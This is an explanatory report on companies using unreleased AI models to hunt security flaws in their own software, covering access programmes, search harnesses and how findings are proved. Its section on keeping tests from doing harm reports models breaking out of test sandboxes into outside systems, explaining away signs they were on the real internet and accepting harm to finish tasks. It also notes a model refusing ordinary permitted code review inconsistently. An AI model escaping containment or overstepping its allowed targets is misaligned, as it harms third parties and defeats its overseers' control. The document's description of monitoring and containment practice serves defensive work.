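# Testing a company's own products with unreleased AI models before launch

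## What is tested, with which models, and why before release

Software companies have long attacked their own products to find security flaws before outsiders do. Since April 2026, some have done this with AI models that are not available to the public. A model's developer uses it to test its own systems or gives selected companies access to test their source code, networks and AI products. They aim to fix the flaws it finds before criminals and hostile states get an equally capable tool. Most published cases concern software already in use rather than products awaiting launch, and most of the accounts come from companies that built the models or got early access to them.

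### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use to do something the owner does not allow. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about.

Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a free operating system that runs many firewalls. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiving one can send back a "selective acknowledgement" that lists which pieces have arrived. OpenBSD failed to reject certain invalid acknowledgements, ones that started before the data still awaiting confirmation. An attacker could exploit this missing check by connecting to a machine and sending it a few such messages,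 which crashed it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) traced the patch in OpenBSD's public code history. It is a short test, added in March 2026, that makes the system skip the bad acknowledgement.

Companies had several ways to look for flaws before these models existed. In code review, one programmer reads another's changes before they enter the product. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. In penetration testing, companies hire people to try to break into their systems. Many also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report. Red-teaming is a broader term for any deliberate attack on one's own system to find its weaknesses.

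All of these methods miss flaws. Reviewers get tired, and hired attackers are expensive and leave after a few weeks. Bounty hunters mostly see a product only once it is public. Fuzzing is cheap and can run continuously, but it catches only the failures that its inputs happen to trigger. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Running a line does not reveal a flaw that appears only with particular values unless those values reach it. A capable model can read the code as a reviewer would, work out which values trigger the flaw, and write an attack to check.

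### Two release dates

"Before release" can refer to either of two deadlines for testing, the launch of the product under test or the day attackers get a model as capable as the one the testers used.

Flaws are easier to fix before launch, when a developer can change the code before any customer has run the flawed version. After launch, the company has to write a patch, distribute it and wait for people to install it, while anyone who owns a copy of the product can search it for the same flaw. The company chooses the launch date and can postpone it.

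Estimates vary of how long defenders have before attackers catch up. In April 2026 Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, estimated that other AI companies would release models like Mythos Preview in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. That summer OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that the open-weight models already published were only a few months behind the frontier in cyber capability. If he was right, attackers probably had something close to the April models by the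 autumn, and defenders kept a head start only with newer models.

Developers can keep a model's hacking abilities from attackers after its public release by blocking those abilities. Anthropic did this when it made its Mythos 5 model broadly available as Claude Fable 5, which refused cyber work that could help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to approved security organisations in September 2026 and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), but kept its strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers. Defenders' head start before the general release was a matter of days, and it lasts longer only if attackers can't get around the blocks.

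A company that misses the chance to test a product before launch may still be able to test it before attackers have comparable models. In most published cases, the browsers, operating systems and libraries had launched years earlier, so the testers only had to stay ahead of attackers' future models. A product that launches after attackers have caught up must withstand such a model from its first day, so the company has only the time before launch to prepare it.

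There is little evidence on that second situation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions that many partners had begun to use Mythos Preview for "pre-release checks", and Brockman describes OpenAI checking code changes before they go live. Neither gives the number of flaws caught that way. Old and new products are also hard to separate in practice, because most software changes constantly and every update is a small launch.

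### How a company gets such a model

Project Glasswing, the best-known programme for this kind of testing, began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic decided against a general release of its Mythos Preview model and instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

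In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security conditions first. The company chose them based on how much damage an attack on them could do, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers on the company's Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of findings with suggested fixes, but they cannot give the model instructions, so they cannot ask it for an exploit.

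Glasswing ended as a separate programme in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up three tiers of access for vetted security professionals, and existing Glasswing members move into the top one. The tiers include the same models but differ in how much of the blocking Anthropic removes. By default, the programme covers only "internal use", meaning security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, which includes testing its own products before launch. Testing on behalf of customers needs separate approval.

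For the middle tier, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires background checks, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outgoing network traffic. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic keeps users' data by default to look for misuse, though some customers are exempt. A firm might reasonably hesitate over this, since the data could include a secret product's source code.

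OpenAI's approach has been broader from early on. It already ran Trusted Access for Cyber when Glasswing began, and it introduced a wider programme, Daybreak, in May, according to The Hacker News (2026). In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers: Blue, for general-purpose models with fewer blocks, and Red, for models trained specially for security work (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval. OpenAI introduced its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that selected Red customers would get it first and the rest over the following weeks. Google's counterpart, the Fairwind Program, gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions.

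In November 2026 the tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI looked like this:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can get it | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Checking and ranking flaws, malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and individuals | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | The same |
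| Anthropic, Specialized Access | High-risk testing of systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | The same |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, code review, checking patches | Approved organisations and individuals | General-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra for a growing group |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Exploit development, red-teaming | Approved organisations and individuals | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers first |

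Several of these models, including Claude Opus 5.5, are on general sale, but the public version of Opus 5.5 blocks most cyber work. So "unreleased" now describes a set of permissions as often as a model, and OpenAI's own measurements suggest how much the permissions matter. OpenAI gave its models a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95.0% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model OpenAI built it from, carried out 1.5% in its public form and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue.

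The gap in skill was much smaller. The specialized model did worse than the general one on a test of finding and reporting flaws in a code repository, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports a similar result for the next generation. The security lab Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps. A company with Blue access can therefore use a very strong model to search its product for flaws, but the model may still refuse to provide the exploit that would show how serious a flaw is.

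Companies without their own access can hire a firm that has it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM and NCC Group among its partners. The partner runs the model and works through the findings with the customer, who never handles the model directly.

AI laboratories can test their products with their own unreleased models without anyone's permission, and they have each model before anyone else does. OpenAI had a strong reason to do this because in July 2026 its agents, while working on a task in a test environment, broke into its own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brockman admitted that the company had underestimated what its models could do. He says OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, checks changes to the company's code and helps developers fix problems before deployment, while other models continuously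 look for ways into its products and infrastructure. This is close to a pure example of the practice, but the only public account of it is OpenAI's own.

### Who should go first

Widely used software already contains serious flaws, and a strong enough model will find them for whoever runs it. Because patches take time to write and distribute, giving defenders the model first means some of the flaws will be fixed before attackers can use it. It also makes sense to begin with the big suppliers, because one repair to a browser protects everybody who installs the update, including small firms that never use the model. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay by David Lie and the security writer Bruce Schneier, a leading critic of the plan, calls this part of it sensible.

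How much a head start achieves depends on whether the supply of flaws can run out, which nobody knows yet. Stamos described two possibilities to Platformer. In the hopeful one, there is a "huge but finite pool" of flaws that defenders can drain. In the gloomy one, every new model finds kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined, and the race starts again. The pool was certainly not empty by November. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working exploits for more than five times as many flaws in the core of Linux as a July study had with GPT-5.6 Sol. This result fits either possibility, because a model that was simply better at exploiting ordinary flaws would also produce it.

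A head start also helps only to the extent that people finish repairs during it. In October, six months into Glasswing, Anthropic (2026) admitted that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", although partners had found many vulnerabilities.

Schneier and Lie mainly objected that a private company was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, while the people its mistakes would harm had no say. They also doubted that 50 large firms had the right knowledge. Models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and Linux. Medical devices, factory control systems and regional banking software resemble it less, and an attacker who knows one of those fields could get results from a model that its own developer could not. They proposed independent audits and funded access for academics and specialists.

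The government has since gained more influence. It takes part in reviews for Anthropic's top tier, and Anthropic reported that in 2026 the government used export controls to order a halt to all use of Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. This provides some check on the company, but not the public audit that Schneier and Lie asked for.

The companies have a better answer to the criticism that smaller organisations are left out, because both have widened their programmes well beyond a list of 50. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, starting with American water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks and others with little money for security. Anthropic lets individual researchers apply for its lowest tier, aims to reply within two days, and offers open-source projects free scans.

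Part of the complaint is still valid, because the most permissive models reach selected customers first. When the whole lead is a few months, a delay of weeks uses up a good share of it. A small firm benefits from patches to the software it buys, but nobody else will test the software it wrote itself. Subsidies also don't supply the engineers to act on the findings, which is presumably why OpenAI's offer includes training. Widening access adds risk too, since each approved user has an account that an attacker might steal. OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk but argues that the benefit to defenders outweighs it.

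Publicity is another reason, since calling a model "too dangerous to release" is excellent advertising. The market for AI cybersecurity is also growing quickly. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. He describes security as an important part of OpenAI's plan to sell more to businesses. Schneier and Lie objected that Anthropic had shown a "highlight reel" without saying how often the model raised false alarms.

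Willison accepted the point about buzz but still thought the caution was justified, for reasons that did not depend on Anthropic's word. The OpenBSD patch was public. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, had said that AI-written security reports to open-source projects had recently gone from obvious rubbish to real findings, and Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on them. A commercial motive is a good reason to distrust the selection of examples, but the flaws are still real. Schneier and Lie report that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. Finding a flaw is easier once someone has announced it, so this does not show that the small models were equal to Mythos, but it does suggest that attackers could already have found some of the flaws in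 April with models available to them.

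## How a model is set to search a company's own systems

A company with access to a strong model first has to decide what the model may see. It can provide the source code its programmers wrote, or only the finished program that customers install. Or it can point the model at a running system, such as a website or an office network, and tell it only what an outsider would know. With each of these options, there are some flaws the model can't find.

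### Source code, installed programs and running systems

Testing usually starts with the source code. A model that reads it has the same access as a reviewer inside the company or a thief who has stolen the code. If the software is open source, anyone has that access. The model can trace data through a whole program, including parts that visitors rarely use. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, which describes more than 500 hours of testing at that security firm, presents this access as the defender's great advantage because outside attackers usually lack it.

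A product's source code does not show how the company runs the product. A storage service with flawless code may still expose its customers' files if somebody leaves the administrator's page open to the internet. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) also describes flaws in the way parts fit together. A third-party component and the company's own code can each be safe alone, but the code may use the component in an unsafe way.

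*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method the team used at Anthropic for programs without source code. The model first reconstructed plausible source code from the machine instructions. In later runs, the team gave the model both the reconstruction and the original program, and advised it to check suspected flaws against the original. The team worked offline and found flaws in closed-source browsers, phone firmware and desktop operating systems.

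This method imitates an attacker who has bought or downloaded a copy of the product. It does not cover anything that stays on the company's servers, and the reconstructed code may be wrong. A company that owns the source code needs the method less, but can still use it to learn what any customer could find. It is often the only option for components from suppliers.

A test on a running system comes closest to a real attack from outside, since it includes the actual settings, firewalls and login pages. But it may never trigger the flawed code, and when an attack fails, the reason is often not visible from outside. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that stands between websites and their visitors, tested its own web application firewall, a filter for malicious requests, this way. *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026) describes a tester that changed each request according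 to what the filter had just blocked or let through, which produces variations that a fixed list of requests might miss. The tester covered six categories of attack and found gaps worth fixing.

A test can also start inside the network. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare post, Cloudflare's red team attacks from outside with frontier models and also runs tests that assume an intruder has already got in. Those tests focus on how far the intruder could get.

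Ziegler's company, XBOW, compared access to source code with access to a live site. It ran old versions of open-source web applications with known flaws and allowed the model 80 actions to find and prove an attack. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 when neither model had the source code, and 55% fewer when both did. Removing access to the live site hurt results more than removing access to the source code, even though every flaw was visible in the code.

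XBOW sells tests of live sites, and its scoring also favours them. An attempt counted only if the system had validated a way to exploit the flaw, and a model that can't try its attack has to get it right without testing. The result probably measures how well models prove flaws as much as how well they find them. The best scores came from having both kinds of access, which a product's owner can usually arrange but an outsider seldom can.

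Companies with many products also have to choose which to search first. Okta, which sells login software to other businesses, began with the programs that customers install themselves. Guillardoy and Nickels write in *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* that the company considered this code the most important to protect. Okta also can't fix this code just by updating its own servers, because customers have to install the update.

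### Why one big request covers so little

A defender has to look everywhere because an attacker needs only one way in, as Ciccone points out in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* (2026). Simply asking a model to find vulnerabilities is therefore a poor instruction for defenders. Cloudflare's engineers first tried this with an ordinary coding agent, a model that can run tools and take many steps by itself, and gave it a whole repository (the store that holds a project's code). Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) reports that the agent produced findings but never meaningfully covered a real codebase.

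Cloudflare estimated that a single coding-agent session on a repository of a hundred thousand lines usefully covers "maybe a tenth of a percent" of what an attacker might target. One cause is the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Once it fills up, the agent's software compresses the older material and may lose an early finding. A coding agent also pursues one idea at a time. This suits writing a new feature, but security researchers settle one narrow question, such as whether a certain form lets visitors run commands on the server, and then repeat the process several thousand times elsewhere.

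On that estimate, a thousand sessions could cover the repository once if somebody divided the work so that no two overlapped. If each session searched a random part instead, a thousand of them would miss about 37% of the repository (0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times), and covering 95% would take about 3,000. Real sessions probably overlap more than that, because Cloudflare saw its model drift towards kinds of attack that had already worked. The tenth of a percent is an engineer's guess rather than a measurement, but dividing the work would still make sense if the true figure were ten times higher.

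Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic gave every agent a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability, but told each one to focus on a different file so that they would not find the same flaw hundreds of times. The model had already graded the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain something interesting. A file of fixed constants got a 1, and one that handled logins or raw data from the internet got a 5. The agents searched the highest-graded files first. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

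A vague instruction can work when something else confines the agent. Cloudflare also narrowed the instruction. It found that a good prompt names one kind of attack and one function, states where untrusted data comes in, and includes a description of the system and a record of earlier searches there. Agents also did better with one question at a time. For example, one agent judged whether the code was faulty, and another judged whether an outsider could reach the fault.

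That last question is hard to answer from a single file or repository. Large companies keep common functions in shared libraries, and a mistake in a library matters only if some product that uses the library lets an attacker's data reach it.

### Cloudflare's harness

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tasks, tools and test machines and collects the results. Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to help improve its harness, and ran the model on more than fifty repositories. The harness scanned open-source projects the company depends on and code that carries customers' traffic. It works in eight stages: recon, hunt, validate, gapfill, dedupe, trace, feedback and report.

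Suppose a company has a library that reads the title stored inside an image file, and three of its products use it. The file lists the title's length before the title itself. The library reserves room for 64 characters, then copies the number listed without checking that they fit. Anyone who sends an image with a 500-character title can overwrite the adjacent memory.

Recon starts with only the repository. One agent reads it from the top down, assigns the subsystems to helpers, and writes a document covering how to build the software, where outside data enters and what an attacker would probably try. The agent also writes the first queue of tasks. For the image library, it would note in the document that files may come from strangers, and one task would be to look for memory errors in the code that reads titles.

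Those tasks go to the hunt stage. Each task names one class of attack and gives a hint about where to look. About fifty hunters typically work at once, with a few helpers each, and they can compile and run test programs in temporary folders. The hunter assigned to titles reads the copying code, makes an image with an overlong title, and runs the library on it, which causes a crash. It passes on the suspected flaw and the test image, and notes that it barely looked at the code for an older image format.

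In the validate stage, a separate agent with a different prompt tries to disprove the finding, and in this case it can't.

Gapfill turns the hunters' notes on areas they only skimmed into new tasks, which counteracts the drift towards favourite attacks. A second hunter now examines the older image format and gets a crash there as well. Dedupe then merges findings that have the same root cause. Both formats use the same unchecked copy, so this stage produces one record with two routes to the fault.

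Cloudflare considers the next stage, trace, the most important. For a confirmed flaw in a shared library, trace starts one agent for every repository that uses the library. The agents follow the calls using an index of function names across the repositories. In the example, a photo-sharing service passes strangers' images straight to the library, so an attacker can reach the flaw. An internal archive reads only images that the company made, and a chat program rejects titles over 64 characters before it calls the library. Trace therefore reports one exposed product and two safe ones.

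Cloudflare notes elsewhere that the protections around the code also matter. A verdict of this kind can go out of date. If programmers later let customers add images to the archive, the flaw becomes reachable there. That is a good reason to repair the library as well as the photo service.

The feedback stage uses the exposed route to create new hunting tasks in the photo service's own repository. A hunter might look for other ways to get an image to the library, such as a feature that imports pictures from a web address, and its findings go through the same stages. In the report stage, an agent fills in a fixed form, corrects entries that break the form's rules and submits the form to a database, where engineers can sort and search the results.

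Some of these stages create new work, so a search can run far longer than one agent's context allows. Cloudflare's harness, described in Jones's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), gets round this limit mainly by keeping all its records in a database outside the model, so a fresh agent can continue from them (sysdesign-wiki's summary of the post, 2026).

The design also lets Cloudflare swap models. Other frontier models in the same harness found a fair number of the same flaws, but they usually did not combine small flaws into one serious attack. Ziegler found that a cheaper model given more time could beat Mythos Preview on XBOW's tests for less money. A company might therefore search widely with a cheap model and save the unreleased one for the hard parts, though neither Cloudflare nor XBOW reports testing this.

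Refusals are a less obvious problem. Mythos Preview at first declined to look for vulnerabilities in one Cloudflare project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. A company that doesn't track refusals could wrongly conclude that code the model never searched has no vulnerabilities.

Cloudflare does not say how many flaws each stage found or removed, so it is hard to tell whether a simpler harness would have done nearly as well. The company also has a commercial interest in the harness, because it now offers customers a service built on it. Firms that want to experiment can adapt Anthropic's open-source reference harness, which is described on ecosyste.ms.

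### Okta's four pipelines

Okta built four pipelines, or sequences of steps, and ran each one over the same set of hundreds of repositories with two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview.

One pipeline, Madara-Scorecard, runs eight steps in sequence and goes back up to three times to cover areas it missed before merging the findings. Another, Sink-Thorough, starts with two scanners in parallel, passes their results through a chain of analysis, and splits them into four batches for a further check. Each step is a fresh session that receives only selected files from the previous step, though the agent can choose to read more. This keeps irrelevant material from filling the model's context, as Cloudflare's narrow tasks do.

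Okta expected the duplication to produce repeated findings, possibly a higher share of false alarms, and more triage, the work of deciding which reports are real and urgent. Its product security engineers spent many weeks triaging, reproducing and reporting findings. Guillardoy and Nickels say the company learned from the duplication which steps worked better, and that different sequences tend to find different types of vulnerability. It can use these lessons to build pipelines for a particular product or kind of flaw.

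Part of that difference may be chance. When Tenable gave Mythos Preview the same target and prompt again, the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30%. Okta could have checked this by comparing four runs of one pipeline with the results of four different pipelines, but Guillardoy and Nickels report no such counts. A company may well gain from searching more than once even if the pipeline's design matters little.

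Repeated searches get expensive, however. One Tenable analyst used more than ten billion tokens in a month, at a cost of $41,700. A company that runs eight combinations on everything could also face a large bill. Tenable, which sells scanning products itself, concluded that such models suit occasional, targeted searches and that conventional scanners should remain the core of a security programme.

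Okta also recorded the session behind every step, keeping only the data needed to rebuild it. An expert who notices something interesting halfway through a search can reopen that step as a live session and tell the model what to try next. The idea comes from a debugging technique in which a developer records a program's run and moves back and forth through it. Because the steps are independent, Okta's engineers could also change one and see how the result changed.

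Okta's main conclusion was that people and agents did best together. Its experts knew which areas were risky, such as complicated login procedures or cryptographic code, and sent the agents there. They also tried giving the models hints about past vulnerabilities. Often an agent reported something that was not itself a vulnerability, but an expert added context, had the agent investigate further and found a real one. Some false alarms are therefore worth checking again before anyone deletes them.

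Carlini and colleagues, however, found almost all of the flaws they reported without human help after the first prompt. Their examples came largely from well-known open-source software, where an outsider can learn most of what matters from the code. An expert probably adds more when the product is private, because much of the useful knowledge about it exists only inside the company. Okta gives no numbers for the benefit of expert help, and some of that benefit may come from the extra time and computing spent on promising leads.

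### Keeping the test from doing harm

A search for vulnerabilities involves real attacks. A successful one may crash the target or destroy data, so the safest target is a copy that nobody depends on. Carlini and colleagues ran each program in a container, a sealed-off compartment on a computer, with no connection to the internet or other systems. Cloudflare tested its firewall in a staging environment, a version of the system set aside for trials.

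Companies that attack a live system can't rely on the model to judge what is safe. XBOW asked models whether given scripts could run without affecting the target site, using borderline cases that its staff had labelled by hand. Mythos Preview judged 77.8% correctly, Opus 4.6 81.2%, and the small model Haiku 4.5 90.1%, though XBOW had tuned the prompts for Haiku. Mythos Preview tended to follow the letter of the rules over their purpose.

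Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that evaluate its models' hacking abilities. The sandbox, a sealed test environment, should have no internet access by default. It should connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. Testers should confirm the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic reviewed its own recent evaluations and found various configuration mistakes that models had exploited, though none of the models had compromised a system outside the sandbox.

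Narrow access limits the damage if something goes wrong. The software company Elastic restricts access this way in its system for checking bug reports from outsiders. One temporary machine analyses a report, never runs untrusted code, and shuts down after 30 minutes whatever it is doing. Another tries to reproduce the flaw and has no access to the full collection of reports. In a product test, the model would similarly get a test account with made-up customers and no passwords that work anywhere else.

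A search of source code can run in complete isolation, but a test on a running network needs some connection, and an agent permitted to attack one target may still attack others. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, warns that an agent aimed at a company's own systems may also attack its suppliers. Anthropic's practices call for listing the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and for giving the model instructions rather than claims about its environment. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the claim may be false and mislead the model about which systems are real.

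Testers should confirm that a task has a solution, since agents that face an impossible one often look for ways around it. A company that searches its own product can't confirm this, because it doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find. But it can make sure the target is switched on and accept "no flaw found" as a complete answer, as Anthropic's researchers did in their searches.

Recordings like Okta's let a company reconstruct what an agent did, but they don't stop the agent. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to use a monitor that follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes beyond the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. In its own evaluations, Anthropic uses a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run. In August it was still preparing similar guidance for partners with access to Mythos 5, including companies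 that test their own products.

Models under test at several laboratories entered outside systems in 2026. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among the laboratories that announced serious containment failures. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames faulty test environments and argues that security standards that had existed for years would have prevented the failures at the AI companies. McKerchar agrees that such standards are the remedy, because the controls that stop a human intruder also stop an AI agent. LobsterBlog quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying, "You just don't test without monitoring." Thallam also suggests that Congress could require developers to report such incidents.

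Anthropic conceded much of this, including that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment when it needed several layers of protection. But it denied that the failures were only operational. Its preliminary investigation suggested that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. McKerchar's account somewhat supports this, because the models behaved differently from one another, and the newest stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. In September, Anthropic announced that METR, an independent evaluator, would investigate.

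Thallam is probably right about prevention wherever a tester can cut the connection completely, since a reckless model can do little damage in a sealed environment. The standards give less assurance against a model unusually good at finding unknown flaws, because a sandbox is also software and may contain such flaws. A test on a live network has to leave a connection open, so how the model behaves matters more. A company that borrows a model can still limit what the model can reach, even though it can't retrain it.

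## How a suspected flaw is proved and rated

A search like Cloudflare's or Okta's produces many suspected flaws. Somebody then has to check whether each one is real and whether an attacker could reach it, and rate how much harm it could do so that engineers know what to fix first.

### Why a convincing report is weak evidence

Language models have read thousands of published vulnerability reports and imitate them well. *When Mythos Owns The Loop* (2026), by the security firm Netskope, points out that a model can write a seemingly flawless analysis of a bug that does not exist. Such a report takes almost no effort to produce, but a programmer may need hours to refute it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes early experiments in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, which produced too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale.

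Newer models still report bugs that don't exist. Cloudflare found that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, mostly hedged with words like "potentially" or "could in theory".

Testers therefore want evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account. For memory errors, this is usually an input that makes the program crash. In ordinary use, the image library in the earlier example may keep running after an overlong title damages its memory, with no sign of a problem. Programmers can build a test copy with AddressSanitizer, which checks memory accesses and stops the program when one goes out of bounds. It also reports where the error happened, and anyone with the same image can repeat the crash. Carlini and colleagues credit such tools for the fact that all 112 Firefox bugs they found with Opus 4.6 and reported were real.

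Other flaws don't crash anything. If a website shows one customer another customer's invoices, for example, the proof has to be a short script that logs in as one customer and fetches the other's invoice. If a newer version has already fixed the flaw, testers can run the same input on both versions and compare the results.

Cloudflare consistently got more false alarms from projects written in C and C++. These languages let programmers handle memory directly, so a reviewer has to consider whether every copy and every length is safe. Rust's compiler rejects most memory mistakes before the program runs, so there is less to suspect. The 112 correct Firefox reports are consistent with this, even though much of Firefox is C++, because Cloudflare had tuned its harness to report too much rather than too little, while Carlini's team could test a suspected flaw by trying to crash the program. C code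 probably raises more suspicions, but they are also the easiest to settle because a crash can confirm them.

### Netskope's three tests

In July 2026, Netskope described three jobs it had given Mythos Preview, all on software the company ships. A claim counted only if something independent could reproduce it from the evidence alone.

In one job, the model looked for memory errors in two Windows drivers that run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. It had the source code and a debugger connected to a test machine. For each suspected error, it had to list every condition that must hold before an attacker's data reaches the faulty line, and then meet each condition on the real product. It then had to crash the driver three times, starting each time from a clean copy of the machine. The model found more than 40 suspected errors in a few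 hours of reading, and nine passed these tests.

Dangerous code is often easy to spot but hard to reach. It may belong to a feature that is off by default, or run only after a check on which program is calling it. In one of the nine cases, the model spotted the fault on its first pass but had to meet five conditions to reach it. Even then nothing crashed, and a tester who stopped there would have dismissed a real flaw. The debugger showed that the faulty read had landed harmlessly in spare room the system had left after the data.

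The model recorded why it rejected each suspected flaw. When Netskope widened the test from ordinary users to administrators, three of them became possible flaws again. This wider test makes the nine findings harder to interpret, because an administrator already controls much of the machine, and Netskope mentions only one flaw that an ordinary user could trigger. The company also describes the rejected patterns as "already known to be safe", which is too strong for any pattern whose safety depends on a setting.

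In another job, the model searched the open-source C and C++ components inside Netskope's product, such as its parsers and database engine. Each finding had to include a build script, a short test program and an input file. Three separate AI readers then tried to disprove it. One assumed that the finder had overlooked a safety check, another redid the arithmetic from the source code, and the third looked for signs that the flaw was already public. The third reader found that nine supposedly new flaws were old ones that already had patches, so Netskope only had to update its copies of the components.

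A fresh copy of Mythos checked the remaining findings in its own sandbox, without the finder's reasoning. It downloaded the component's current code, built it with AddressSanitizer and ran it on the input. A finding counted only if the crash occurred in the component's own code rather than in the test program. Seventeen flaws passed, and Netskope lists one as critical, three as high, nine as medium and four as low. The two best came from telling the model to read a component's last security fix and check whether it was complete.

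Netskope withheld the reasoning because a model that grades its own work tends to justify the answer it already favors. A second copy of the same model still has the same training, so it might misread the code in the same way. Cloudflare uses a different model for its second opinion. The risk of a repeated misreading is smaller in Netskope's design because AddressSanitizer determines whether a memory error occurred.

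This job required less proof than the kernel job in one respect. The test program calls the component directly, so a crash proves that the component is faulty but not that an outsider's data can reach the fault through Netskope's product.

For the remaining job, Netskope gave the model two installed versions of its Windows client and no source code. The model had to compare them to work out which changes were security fixes, then find an input that crashed the old version and ran cleanly on the new one. An input that crashed both would reveal a real flaw, but not the one the update fixed. If the input crashed neither, the model had misread the change. A fresh copy of the model ran each test three times on the old version and twice on the new one.

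About 1,700 functions had changed. The model ranked them by how much each change looked like a security fix and checked whether an attacker could reach the old code, which left 12 candidates. Four of these passed. The hardest took three attempts over three days, and the third succeeded using notes from the first two.

Five runs, three on the old version and two on the new, are not many for a flaw that depends on timing, as that one did. If a flaw shows up in half of all runs, the chance that it crashes the old version in all three is only one in eight. Even if the update fixed nothing, both runs on the new version would be clean a quarter of the time. Netskope had better evidence in this case, because the old version crashed in five runs out of five and a counter on the new version showed that the test never reached the faulty code.

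The model also read the four reports together and, without being asked, described how three of the flaws could be chained to give an ordinary user full control of a Windows 11 machine. It identified the one fix that would break the chain, which would help Netskope decide what to repair first for customers on the old version. But Netskope doesn't say that anyone ran the chain, and under its own rule a description doesn't count as a finding.

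All these figures come from Netskope, which sells security products. The company does not say how many real flaws, if any, its strict standard of proof excluded because the model failed to prove them.

### How often findings hold up

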